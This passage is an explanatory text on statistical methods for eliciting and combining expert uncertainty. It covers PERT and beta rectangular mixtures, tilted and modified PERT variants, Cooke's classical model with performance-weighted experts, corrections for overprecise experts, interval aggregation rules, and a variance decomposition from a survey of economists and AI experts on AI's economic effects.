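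Asking the expert more questions can reduce the analyst's uncertainty. If the expert in the example gives a 97.5% quantile of about 3.1, the normal curve fits, and if the answer is about 4.9, the mixture fits. The expert's own doubt about whether the standard deviation is 1 or 3 will remain until there are outcomes to learn from.

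## Mixture distributions as an alternative to PERT

PERT gives the same distribution to every expert who names the same three numbers. In 2008 Hahn proposed adding a fourth number, the certainty weight θ, which is the share of the distribution that keeps PERT's peaked shape. The rest goes to a flat distribution over the same range. Hahn named the result the beta rectangular distribution, "rectangular" being another word for flat. Its density at a value x between the lowest value a and the highest value b is

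$$f(x)=\theta\,f_{\text{PERT}}(x)+\frac{1-\theta}{b-a}$$

The mixture is the PERT distribution when θ is 1 and the uniform distribution when θ is 0. A simulation draws each value from PERT with probability θ and from the uniform distribution otherwise. An engineer could therefore think of 1 − θ as the chance that the next repair is an unusual one, for which they know from experience only that it will fall somewhere in the range.

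### How the weight changes the estimate

If the most likely value is in the middle of the range, both parts have the same mean, and the variance of the mixture is the weighted average of the two variances. PERT's shorthand gives the peaked part a variance of (b − a)²/36, and a flat distribution has (b − a)²/12, so the mixture has

$$\theta\,\frac{(b-a)^2}{36}+(1-\theta)\,\frac{(b-a)^2}{12}=\frac{(b-a)^2(3-2\theta)}{36}$$

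The variance triples as θ falls from 1 to 0. (The shorthand is exact for a symmetrical beta distribution with both parameters equal to 4. The version in modern software has both equal to 3, which changes the result to (b − a)²(7 − 4θ)/84.)

When the most likely value is off-centre, the two parts have different means, and the gap between them adds to the spread:

$$\text{variance}=\theta V_P+(1-\theta)V_F+\theta(1-\theta)(\mu_P-\mu_F)^2$$

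Here V and μ are the variance and mean of each part, with P for PERT and F for flat. For the turbine repair, with a lowest value of 2 weeks, a most likely value of 4 and a highest value of 12, PERT has a mean of 5 and a variance of 3. The flat distribution has a mean of 7 and a variance of 8.33. If θ is 0.5, the mixture has a mean of 6 weeks and a variance of 1.5 + 4.17 + 1 = 6.67. Its standard deviation is 2.58 weeks, compared with 1.73 for PERT alone.

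| θ | Mean | Standard deviation | Central 80% interval | Chance of more than 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (PERT) | 5.0 | 1.73 | 2.9 to 7.5 | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 5.5 | 2.25 | 2.9 to 8.8 | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 2.58 | 2.9 to 10.0 | 10.2% |
| 0.25 | 6.5 | 2.78 | 3.0 to 10.7 | 15.1% |
| 0 (flat) | 7.0 | 2.89 | 3.0 to 11.0 | 20% |

Nearly all the widening happens at the upper end, where even slight flattening has a large effect. A θ of 0.9 raises the chance that a repair takes longer than 10 weeks from 0.4% to 2.4%.

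One row of the table is close to what the second engineer, who has never seen this repair, believes. No row fits the first engineer, who has watched dozens of these repairs take about 4 weeks. That engineer is more certain than PERT allows, and the mixture is never narrower than PERT because θ cannot go above 1.

### Asking the expert for the weight

Hahn and López Martín suggest eliciting θ informally as a percentage, from no extra uncertainty (0) to complete uncertainty (1). This scale reverses the meaning of θ in their own equations. If an expert wanted slightly more uncertainty than PERT, an analyst using the scale would record 0.2, and the formula would then make the distribution 80% flat. Since the method's developers mixed up the two ends, an expert new to it probably will too.

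Nobody seems to have tested whether experts can give θ reliably. Hahn and López Martín illustrate their method on a published plan for an electronics project, which has three time estimates for each task but no confidence judgments. They assume values of θ and compare the results. López Martín's doctoral thesis, *Generación de distribuciones aplicables en ambiente de incertidumbre* (2010), does the same with the same plan and reports that Hahn's original article did too.

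Experts may be overconfident when they choose θ, because it is another confidence rating and the people in Welsh and Begg's experiments were much too confident in their own ranges.

A safer method is to ask for a probability and work backwards. Suppose the engineer says there is a 10% chance that the repair will take more than 10 weeks. PERT gives that event 0.4% and the flat distribution gives it 20%, so

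$$0.004\,\theta+0.20\,(1-\theta)=0.10$$

and θ is 0.51. Now the engineer has answered a question about repairs, and the analyst can later check such answers against outcomes. The method also exposes a bad fit. If the engineer had said 25%, no value of θ would work, because even the flat distribution allows only 20%. The analyst would then know that the range or the shape is wrong.

### Replacing the peaked part

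*An alternative for robust estimation in Project Management* (López Martín, Garcia Garcia and colleagues, 2012) reports three faults in Hahn's mixture. The mixture has no simple formula for the probability of finishing by a given date, its parameters are hard to interpret, and the kurtosis of its beta part (a measure of how much of the spread comes from rare extreme values) is too low. The paper keeps the flat part and replaces the beta distribution with one of two other peaked curves.

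One of these is the two-sided power distribution, which van Dorp and Kotz (2002), in *A novel extension of the triangular distribution and its parameter estimation*, designed as a more flexible triangle. Its density rises from the lowest value to the most likely one and falls again to the highest, and a number n sets how sharply. The curve is flat when n is 1, triangular when n is 2, and increasingly spiky above that. Its mean is

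$$\frac{a+(n-1)m+b}{n+1}$$

which equals the PERT mean when n is 5. Van Dorp and Kotz suggest asking the expert how important the most likely value is compared with either end of the range. "Equally important" gives a triangle, and "four times as important" gives the PERT mean. The question is easy to ask, but "importance" is not something that an outcome can confirm or contradict.

The new curves do make θ easier to calculate. If the expert gives a chance s that the quantity will exceed some value x above the most likely one, then

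$$\theta=\frac{1-s\,\dfrac{b-a}{b-x}}{1-\left(\dfrac{b-x}{b-m}\right)^{n-1}}$$

For an engineer who estimates a 10% chance of more than 10 weeks, this gives 0.50 when n = 5. But the lack of a formula matters little today, because the beta version needed only the one-line equation above, and any spreadsheet can calculate the 0.4% that goes into it.

The kurtosis complaint is also weaker than it sounds. López Martín and colleagues give 3, the kurtosis of a normal curve, as the limit for the beta distribution. That limit holds for symmetrical beta distributions, but by the formula in López Martín's thesis, the kurtosis of a PERT distribution reaches 4.2 when the most likely value is at one end of the range.

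The mixture leaves n free, so its peak can be sharper than PERT's while the flat part keeps some probability in the tails. Setting n to 20 and θ to 0.9 gives the turbine repair an 87% chance of taking between 3 and 5 weeks and a 2% chance of taking more than 10, compared with 43% and 0.4% under PERT. An engineer who remembers dozens of ordinary repairs and a few bad ones would recognise the mixture's figures but not PERT's.

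An engineer who thinks that half of all repairs finish in under 4 weeks still cannot express that belief with this mixture. In a two-sided power distribution, the probability below the most likely value always equals that value's position in the range. The most likely value here, 4 weeks, is a fifth of the way from 2 to 12, so the curve puts 20% of the probability below it whatever n is. The flat part also puts 20% there, so changing θ does not help.

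López Martín also shows how to find n and θ from two quantiles, one on each side of the peak, and reports that the equations sometimes have no solution. In one such example from the thesis, which uses the biparabolic curve (the other replacement for the beta), the expert puts 0.1% of the probability in the lowest 5% of the range and 5% in the highest 7%. The flat part spreads its weight evenly over the range, so that weight can be at most 2% to fit the first answer but must be about 70% to fit the second. Experts will often give answers like these when their doubts are all on one side, as is common with costs and delays.

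The thesis also has the best evidence on how much the choice of curve matters. López Martín simulated the 29-task electronics project a million times with each mixture. The table gives the number of days within which the project has a 95% chance of finishing, using each curve's default sharpness.

| θ | Beta | Two-sided power | Biparabolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8 | 55.3 | 54.7 |
| 0.75 | 57.7 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
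| 0.5 | 59.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| 0.25 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 61.0 |

Once a quarter of the weight is on the uniform component, changing the curve moves the date by half a day or less, while changing θ still moves it by about three days. The successors therefore improved the curve, although the date depends mostly on θ, which nobody has shown experts can give. López Martín takes the narrower intervals from the new curves as a sign of smaller estimation error, but the comparison includes no actual completion times, and without them a narrow interval is not evidence of accuracy.

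### Tilting the flat part

Hahn and López Martín dealt with one-sided doubt in 2015 by letting the flat part slope. Their tilted beta distribution replaces it with a straight line whose height, at a position r between 0 (the lowest value) and 1 (the highest), is

$$2v-2(2v-1)\,r$$

The line is flat when v is ½. When v is 0, it rises from zero at the low end to twice the flat height at the high end, and when v is 1, it falls from twice the flat height to zero. For the turbine with θ at 0.5, the steepest upward slope (v = 0) raises the mean from 6.0 to 6.8 weeks and the chance of more than 10 weeks from 10% to 18%.

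An outside reviewer, such as a risk manager, chooses the slope to correct for optimism, which probably makes the estimates too short. Hahn and López Martín support this with several surveys, including one by Snow and colleagues (2007) in which 56 software project managers were twice as likely to lean towards optimism as towards pessimism. The most common reason the managers gave was that they did not want to deliver bad news. But that survey concerned progress reports on work already under way, and someone estimating a task for an analyst may not have the same motive as a manager who biases a report to a superior.

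Even where the bias is real, correcting for it in the distribution makes it harder to detect later. Vose Software's *Distributions used in modeling expert opinion*, a guide from a company that sells risk-analysis software, considers a similar proposal to offset overconfidence by using triangular distributions, which are wider than PERT distributions. The company prefers to model the expert's opinion as precisely as possible, so that a consistent bias shows up over time and the organisation can correct it. The same reasoning applies to the tilt, because if the file contains only the tilted curve, nobody can later tell whether the expert or the reviewer was wrong.

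The published method for finding v also seems to contain a mistake. The analyst asks for the probability of finishing on one day and on the next, multiplies the difference by the number of days in the range to get a slope, and sets v to (2 − slope)/4. Suppose a job lasts up to ten weeks and has the steepest possible upward tilt, so that the probabilities for successive weeks are 1%, 3%, 5% and so on up to 19%. The difference of 0.02 gives a slope of 0.2 and a v of 0.45, which would mean an almost flat distribution. Multiplying by ten a second time gives a slope of 2 and the correct v of 0. The verbal guide in the same passage is also reversed, because it describes a v of 1 as fully pessimistic when the equations make short times more likely at that value.

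In Hahn and López Martín's own simulation of the electronics project, the tilt had a moderate effect. With θ at 0.5, the project had a 95% chance of finishing within 62.8 days for the steepest upward slope, 59.6 days with no slope and 57.7 days for a v of 0.75, which favours short times. All three are longer than PERT's 53.9 days because PERT puts very little probability near the top of each task's range, and even a line that leans towards short times adds some there.

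### Changing PERT's weight of 4

An analyst can also make PERT flatter without mixing anything, by replacing the 4 in its formula with an adjustable number γ:

$$\text{mean}=\frac{a+\gamma m+b}{\gamma+2},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{(\text{mean}-a)(b-\text{mean})}{\gamma+3}$$

The distribution is still a beta, with parameters 1 + γ(m − a)/(b − a) and 1 + γ(b − m)/(b − a). It is the ordinary PERT distribution when γ is 4 and flat when γ is 0. López Martín credits Golenko-Ginzburg and Herrerías with reaching the same generalisation by separate routes, and links γ to confidence in the most likely value. Vose Software, which sells a version called the modified PERT distribution, has the analyst plot several curves for the same three numbers and ask the expert to pick the one that fits best.

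For the turbine, a γ of 1 gives a mean of 6 weeks, the same as the mixture with θ at 0.5, but the uncertainty is spread differently across the range in the two distributions.

| Turbine repair | PERT (γ = 4) | Mixture (θ = 0.5) | Adjusted PERT (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.73 | 2.58 | 2.45 |
| Chance of 3 to 5 weeks | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Chance of more than 10 weeks | 0.4% | 10.2% | 7.0% |
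| Chance of more than 11.5 weeks | 0.001% | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Lowering γ flattens the peak and spreads its probability outwards, but the curve still falls to zero at both ends. The mixture keeps more of the peak and puts much more probability close to the limits. It suits an engineer who thinks "probably a normal repair, but it could be one of the strange ones", while the adjusted PERT suits one who is unsure about the whole range. An analyst could find out which is closer to the engineer's view by asking for the chance of more than 11.5 weeks.

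Unlike θ, γ can also make the distribution narrower than PERT. But raising γ to express more confidence in the most likely value shrinks the tail too. At a γ of 20, the chance that the repair takes more than 8 weeks falls below one in 6,000, which is too low if the engineer remembers several repairs that took longer than that.

### What the flat part assumes

All these distributions assign zero probability to values outside the expert's minimum and maximum. In Alpert and Raiffa's experiments, nearly half the true values fell outside people's supposed minimum and maximum. No choice of θ, n, v or γ could have captured those values, because each only moves probability around inside the range. Experts can use the certainty weight to express uncertainty about where in the range the answer is, but not doubt about the range itself.

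The mixture also ends abruptly at its limits. With θ at 0.5, the turbine has about a 5% chance of being finished in its twelfth week and no chance of being finished in its thirteenth. Vose Software considers the flat distribution a very poor model of expert opinion, partly because of its abrupt ends and partly because experts who can give limits nearly always have some view about the most likely value. The mixture takes that view into account but still has abrupt ends.

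A flat distribution also depends on the scale, as it did with repair times and working speeds, and the effect is very large when a range covers several powers of ten. Suppose an expert is sure only that some invention will arrive between 1 and 100 years from now. A distribution that is flat in years gives a chance of (10 − 1)/99, or 9%, that it arrives before year 10. One that is flat in the logarithm of years gives 50%, because 10 is ten times 1 and 100 is ten times 10. The median is 50.5 years on the first scale and 10 years on the second.

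Mixing in a peaked part reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the expert names 10 years as the most likely time, PERT puts 22% of the probability before year 10. With θ at 0.5, the mixture puts 16% there if the flat part is flat in years and 36% if it is flat in log-years. The analyst's choice of scale can therefore more than double the chance of an early arrival, and an expert who chose a θ of 0.5 to show ignorance would not know this. For quantities like this, the analyst should show the expert both figures before choosing a scale.

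The flat part also pulls the mean towards the middle of the range, regardless of what the expert believes. For the turbine, this adds a week, making the forecast more cautious. But if the engineer had said 2, 10 and 12 weeks, PERT's mean would be 9 weeks and the mixture's would be 8 with θ at 0.5, so admitting to more uncertainty would have made the forecast more optimistic.

The pull also makes the estimate more sensitive to the worst case. If the engineer raises the maximum from 12 to 20 weeks, the PERT mean rises from 5.0 to 6.3 weeks, and the mixture mean rises from 6.0 to 8.7. Each extra week on the maximum moves the mixture mean twice as far as the PERT mean. The least certain experts therefore have forecasts that depend most on an extreme value, which is usually the number they know least about.

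### Mixtures without fixed limits

Mixing does not itself cause these problems. The mixture of two normal curves that described an uncertain spread had no limits, and an analyst can build a forecast from other curves without limits in the same way. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (Orr, 2025) describes how users of the forecasting website Metaculus can do this on screen. A user sees a timeline with a logistic curve over it, which is a bell shape with slightly heavier tails than a normal curve. One slider moves the centre, and two others set the width on the left and on the right. The user can combine up to five curves and give each a weight. The screen shows the median and quartiles of the combined forecast.

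The turbine engineer might put 80% of the weight on a narrow curve centred at 4 weeks, for an ordinary repair, and 20% on a wide one centred at 10 weeks, for a repair that needs a new part. The probability of finishing within x weeks is then

$$F(x)=\frac{0.8}{1+e^{-(x-4)/0.5}}+\frac{0.2}{1+e^{-(x-10)/2}}$$

where 0.5 and 2 set the widths of the two curves. This gives an 80% interval of 3.0 to 10.0 weeks, almost the same as the beta rectangular distribution with θ at 0.5. But it leaves a 5% chance that the repair takes more than 12 weeks, where the bounded mixture leaves none. Each weight also has a plain meaning, the chance that the repair needs a new part, which the engineer may be able to estimate from past jobs. One price is a small probability of impossible values, here a 0.2% chance of a repair time below zero.

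The difference grows if the repair continues for longer. Suppose 11 weeks have passed and the turbine still isn't fixed. Under the beta rectangular distribution, as under PERT, the work is certain to be finished within another week. The layered forecast gives a 71% chance that it will take longer, since a repair that has lasted 11 weeks is almost certainly one of the slow kind.

Orr studied how people revise forecasts as time passes. In late 2021 and early 2022, Metaculus users forecast when the Omicron wave of COVID-19 would peak in Virginia, and they could update their forecasts as often as they liked. Orr excluded forecasts made before the wave began and two that gave dates already past, which left 401 forecasts from 39 people. The wave peaked on 13 January 2022. For most of the period, the forecasts put the peak somewhat too late.

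Orr compared the forecasts with a model by Griffiths and Tenenbaum, in which people start from a belief about how long such events usually last, rule out durations shorter than the time already elapsed, and predict from what is left. If the starting belief stays fixed, the predicted duration has to grow as the elapsed time approaches it. Someone whose prediction stays the same must therefore have changed their starting belief in a strange way. For example, a train passenger who predicts a 50-minute trip after 41 minutes could believe that such trips typically take 50 minutes, but to make the same prediction after 49 minutes, the passenger would have to believe that they typically take 32.

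The forecasters did something in between. While the predicted peak was far off, the model's implied starting belief stayed close to the prediction. The two diverged only when the predicted date was less than five days away, and three of the six most active forecasters then moved their dates later, which narrowed the gap again. Forecasters also expected an earlier peak when cases were rising fast and a later one when growth slowed. That is sensible, since an epidemic that spreads quickly ends sooner, but the model does not account for case counts. Orr calls these findings provisional because a few very active people supplied many of the forecasts and nobody controlled what they saw.

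The study does not show whether layered curves produce well-calibrated intervals, because Orr reduced each forecast to its median date before analysing it. The median can also be misleading when a forecast has two humps. If a forecaster gave equal weight to a peak in early January and one in late February, their median would fall around the end of January, a date they thought unlikely. Scoring the full curves would have avoided this, but all 401 forecasts concerned the same peak, so their hit rate would be little evidence of how the same people's intervals would do on other questions.

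## Scoring, correcting and combining the intervals of several experts

Experts who study the same question often give conflicting intervals, and the analyst has to combine them into one. Weighting everyone equally is simple, but then an expert whose 90% intervals usually miss the true value has as much influence as one whose intervals usually contain it. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and colleagues developed a way to weight experts by their answers to test questions. They called it the classical model, and analysts have since used it to study nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and foodborne disease.

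### How the classical model works

The analyst begins by writing seed questions, usually about ten, from the experts' own field. The experts do not know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. For example, one seed question in a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. Each expert gives a 5%, 50% and 95% quantile for every seed question and for every question the study is meant to answer. Seed questions have to come from the field because experts' performance on almanac questions did not predict their performance on questions from their own work (Cooke, Mendel and Thijs, 1988).

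The three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins. If an expert is calibrated, the true answers should fall into them in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, which means 1, 9, 9 and 1 out of 20 questions. Suppose they actually fall 4, 6, 7 and 3. The analyst compares the actual counts n with the expected counts e:

$$2\sum_i n_i\ln\frac{n_i}{e_i}=2\left(4\ln\frac{4}{1}+6\ln\frac{6}{9}+7\ln\frac{7}{9}+3\ln\frac{3}{1}\right)\approx 9.3$$

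If an expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The probability that it exceeds 9.3 is then about 0.026. This probability, a p-value, is the expert's calibration score. The best possible score is 1.

An expert could get a good calibration score with very wide intervals, so the analyst also calculates an information score. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes the calculation. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, then extends it at both ends, typically by 10%. If a bin has probability p and takes up a share r of this range, the information score for the question is

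$$\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

and the expert's overall score is the average over the seed questions. Suppose the range for a turbine repair is 1 to 13 weeks. An expert who gives quantiles of 4, 5 and 7 weeks scores 1.0. Halving the distances from the median, to 4.5, 5 and 6 weeks, raises the score to 1.6.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. The table shows the result for three experts who each answered 20 seed questions.

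| Expert | True answers in the four bins | Hit rate of 90% intervals | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 6, 7, 3 | 65% | 0.026 | 1.6 | 28% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 70% | 0.105 | 1.0 | 72% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 50% | 0.00014 | 2.0 | 0.2% |

Expert C gives the narrowest intervals but has almost no influence, as Cooke intended. Information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so narrow intervals cannot make up for poor calibration. The analyst then averages the experts' distributions using these weights.

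Many analysts also give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a set cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.05, expert B would get all the weight. In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) examined 530 experts from 49 studies and found that only 27% reached 0.05. Some analysts instead choose the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score, which often leaves just one or two experts with any weight.

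In theory, the cut-off also ensures that experts get their best expected long-run score by reporting what they believe. However, Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether experts have a reason to be honest about each quantity. Cooke's proof does not fully answer this question because it concerns an expert's average probabilities over many questions.

The scores are also noisy. B's calibration score is four times as high as A's because of a single answer, which fell just outside A's interval or just inside B's. Most studies have only half as many seed questions as this example. Cooke acknowledges that ten questions can reveal only gross differences between experts, but argues that panels usually contain such differences.

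There is good evidence that these differences are more than luck. In each of 58 studies, Cooke randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the experts who had given them, and repeated this 1,000 times. If the experts in each panel were equally good, the real panel's average calibration score would rank, on average, at the 50th percentile of the shuffled versions. The actual average was about the 76th percentile. Cooke estimates that the experts may be interchangeable in a fifth to a quarter of the studies.

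### Do the weights help on new questions?

Performance weights gave a better combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights on the seed questions in 53 of Cooke's 58 studies. This is weak evidence, because the same questions determined the weights. A better test would use the questions the study was about, but analysts seldom learn those answers in time. Researchers have therefore held back some seed questions, calculated weights from the others and checked how well the weighted distribution predicts the answers to the ones held back.

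Clemen was the first to test performance weights out of sample, holding back one question at a time in 14 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine, which could easily be chance. In reply, Cooke (2008) called out-of-sample performance the most important issue Clemen had raised. Lin and Cheng repeated the test on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights. When they extended it to 40 studies in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009), the advantage was no longer significant.

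In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) object that holding back one question at a time is biased against performance weights. If an expert does well on nine questions and misses the tenth badly, holding back the tenth raises the expert's score, so the expert has the most influence on the question they got wrong. Colson and Cooke also found large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and those published earlier for the same studies.

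One recommended way to test performance weights is to hold back a fifth of the questions, repeat this for every possible selection and average the results. In 26 of 33 newer studies, performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights scored better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least that lopsided in favor of performance weights would be about one in five million.

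The advantage of performance weighting comes entirely from narrower distributions. On the questions held back, the average calibration score was slightly worse with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54), but the gain in information more than made up for this. With ten seed questions, the test also holds back only two at a time, and two answers are very little evidence about calibration. Calibration scores therefore vary much less than in a full study, and the information score influences the result more than it is meant to in the classical model.

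The choice of a chi-square score does not seem to explain why performance weights did better than equal weights. Rongen and colleagues rescored the combined distributions with four other measures of calibration, and three also favoured performance weights. The fourth favoured equal weights, but it rewards intervals that are too wide. Unlike the tests on held-back questions, this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them.

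Cooke helped write all the recent analyses that favour the method, and the data come from studies by its users, so a large independent test would be valuable. For now, the evidence supports performance weights for an analyst who wants a narrower distribution and can accept slightly worse calibration. They help most when the panel contains at least one very good expert. In the 49 studies, performance weights gave a combined score that averaged 2.1 times the equal-weight score when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times when it was lower.

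### Correcting an overprecise expert

Weighting does not help if every expert is overprecise, or if there is only one. The analyst could then correct the answers instead. Clemen and Lichtendahl developed a method that estimates three factors from an expert's record. One factor, β, multiplies the median. The other two, α for the lower side and α for the upper side, multiply the distances from the median to the ends of the interval. If the expert gives L, R and U as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, the corrected values are

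$$R^*=\beta R,\qquad L^*=R^*-\alpha_L(R-L),\qquad U^*=R^*+\alpha_U(U-R)$$

Clemen and Lichtendahl applied the method to the space-debris expert whose 90% intervals had missed 18 times in 26. The estimated factors were about 0.41 for β, 2.07 for the lower side and 7.73 for the upper side. For the next year, the expert had given a median of 712 objects and an interval from 572 to 865. Multiplying 712 by 0.41 gives a corrected median of 292. The lower end becomes 292 − 2.07 × (712 − 572), or about 2, and the upper end becomes 292 + 7.73 × (865 − 712), or about 1,475. The full calculation also allows for uncertainty about the factors, and gives a median of 335 and an interval from 2 to 1,490.

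They also built a version for experts who have no track record. It assumes that a new expert resembles the seven in the debris study, who were overprecise as a group. If the new expert gives quantiles of 400, 450 and 500, the corrected quantiles are 38, 417 and 1,202.

These corrections are so large that the expert's answer contributes very little. Over the 26 years, the actual number of objects ranged from 12 to 823. If the next year is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 27 years, it has a 25 in 27 (93%) chance of falling inside that range. The historical range therefore gives slightly more confidence than the corrected 90% interval, is little more than half as wide, and doesn't require an expert. Correction is more useful when the expert knows something that isn't in the record.

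The method also assumes that the old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that the analyst has no reason to expect the expert's errors on the new question to differ from those on the old ones. This is plausible for the same count one year later, but much less so if the record concerns launches and the new question is how much damage a collision would do. An expert who overestimates launches by a factor of 2.5 may be right about damage, in which case multiplying the median by 0.41 would make it much too low. The classical model similarly assumes that experts who do well on seed questions will do well on the others. But a bad correction can produce a forecast that no expert believes, whereas a badly chosen weight can only favour the wrong expert.

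The assumption also fails if the expert changes. Suppose the debris expert learns from the misses and gives 2, 335 and 1,490 unprompted. An analyst who kept applying the old factors would raise the upper end to about 9,000. The statistician Leonard Savage warned in 1971 that an expert who suspects such adjustments may start to compensate for them, putting both sides "on the escalator to perdition". Clemen and Lichtendahl admit they have no strong counterargument, but believe that most experts would want to be calibrated and that the two sides could agree on a suitable system.

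### Rules for combining intervals

Without a record, the analyst can still combine the intervals by a fixed rule, but the result depends heavily on the rule. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert gives a 90% interval of 0 to 1 and another 10 to 11. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely. The outer envelope, from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end, is 0 to 11. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution with two humps, whose 90% interval is nearly as wide as the envelope.

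Averaging the ends of the experts' intervals is popular because it is easy, and some analysts do it without realising there is an alternative. The combined interval is as wide as the experts' intervals are on average, however much the experts disagree. Colson and Cooke report that the resulting distributions had calibration scores below 0.05 in 18 of 33 studies, and below 0.001 in nine.

Averaging experts' medians can also make the central estimate less accurate. On the CDC's salmonella question, 48 experts' medians averaged 533 positive samples, but the true number was 200. When Cooke and colleagues averaged the experts' whole distributions with equal weights, the median of the result was close to 200, because a few very high answers affect it less. Over 570 predictions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the typical error from averaging distributions.

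But if each expert is already calibrated, averaging their probabilities makes the combined distribution too wide, because their disagreement adds to its width. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed that an average of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) suggested that averaging quantiles may be better. The right rule therefore depends partly on how overprecise the experts are.

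Park and Budescu show this in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* by reanalysing earlier experiments. They put people into random groups of different sizes, combined each group's intervals by several rules and counted how often the combined intervals contained the truth. One rule, their own, takes the lower quartile of the group's lower ends and the upper quartile of the upper ends, which gives a wide interval but ignores the most extreme answers. For the probability average, they treated each person's interval as part of a normal distribution.

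The table compares two of the experiments. In one, 25 students gave 80% intervals for quantities such as car prices and film earnings, and were very overprecise. In the other, 63 business students gave 90% intervals for stock prices, and their individual hit rate was already 82%.

| Rule | Very overprecise group (80% wanted) | Slightly overprecise group (90% wanted) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ends | Never above 65% | Close to 90% |
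| Median of the ends | Never above 65% | Closest to 90% |
| Average of the probabilities | Never above 65% | Above 90% in groups of four or more |
| Outer quartiles | 81.5% in groups of eight, 83% in groups of 16 | Above 90% in groups of four or more |
| Outer envelope | Well above 80% in large groups | 99.4% in groups of eight |

In a third, harder experiment, 33 traders at a German bank and 62 finance students gave 90% intervals that contained the truth 33% of the time on general knowledge questions and 22% on economics and finance questions. Taking the average or median of the interval endpoints produced intervals that contained the truth far less than 90% of the time, even in groups of 64. Averaging the probabilities worked fairly well on one set of questions but gave intervals that were too wide on the other.

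The envelope's coverage approached 100% on both sets because each new member can widen the interval but not narrow it. A large enough group will therefore nearly always produce an interval that contains the truth but is too wide to use. When Park and Budescu scored the intervals on width as well as misses, the envelope became worse as groups grew, while the outer-quartile rule and the average of the ends generally improved.

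The outer-quartile rule did best with the very overprecise groups, but it takes the same quartiles whether the analyst wants 80% or 90% intervals. It works when the extra width happens to match the group's overprecision, so the analyst needs to know roughly how overprecise the group is. Even a short set of seed questions would help the analyst decide whether to use the rule, although it might be too short to rank the individual experts.

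### How much of the spread is disagreement?

Averaging probabilities has another advantage, which is that the analyst can separate the experts' own uncertainty from their disagreement. Suppose n experts have equal weight, and expert i has a mean of μᵢ and a variance of σᵢ². The average square of the quantity under expert i's distribution is σᵢ² + μᵢ². To get the variance of the mixture, the analyst averages these over the experts and subtracts the square of the overall mean, μ̄:

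$$\text{variance}=\frac1n\sum_i(\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2)-\bar\mu^2=\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i^2+\frac1n\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$$

The variance of the mixture is the experts' average variance plus the variance of their means. Suppose one engineer expects a repair to take 4 weeks, with a standard deviation of 1, and another expects 8 weeks, with a standard deviation of 2. Their average variance is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, and the variance of their means is 4. The total is 6.5, so disagreement accounts for 62% of it. If both distributions are normal, averaging their quantiles gives a standard deviation of only 1.5 weeks, compared with 2.55 for the mixture, because quantile averaging does not add the variance of the means.

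*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents included 69 economists and 52 AI experts, who worked at AI companies or in policy research. Each person gave 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for several economic measures in 2030 and 2050. They gave a second set assuming rapid AI progress, with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and estimated the probability of that scenario.

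Karger and colleagues fitted a distribution to each person's answers and averaged the distributions, giving some economists more weight so that the sample better matched the people they had invited. They then divided the variance into four parts. For the economists' forecasts of annual US economic growth in the five years to 2030, the parts were:

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
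| Each person's uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about whether AI progress will be rapid | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Disagreement about whether AI progress will be rapid | 0.3% |

About 84% of the variance is therefore each economist's own uncertainty, and 16% is disagreement between them. Complete agreement among the economists would narrow the forecast only slightly, reducing the total standard deviation from 1.49 to 1.37 percentage points.

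Disagreement matters more for 2050, especially among the AI experts. The next table gives its share of the variance for four of the measures.

| Measure | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2030 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 16% | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| Labour force participation | 12% | 40% | 16% | 62% |
| Unemployment | 16% | 25% | 15% | 31% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% | 14% | 19% | 17% | 18% |

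Disagreement outweighs uncertainty only in the 62% case. AI experts disagree so much about how many people will be working or looking for work in 2050 that the result would depend heavily on which experts the researchers asked.

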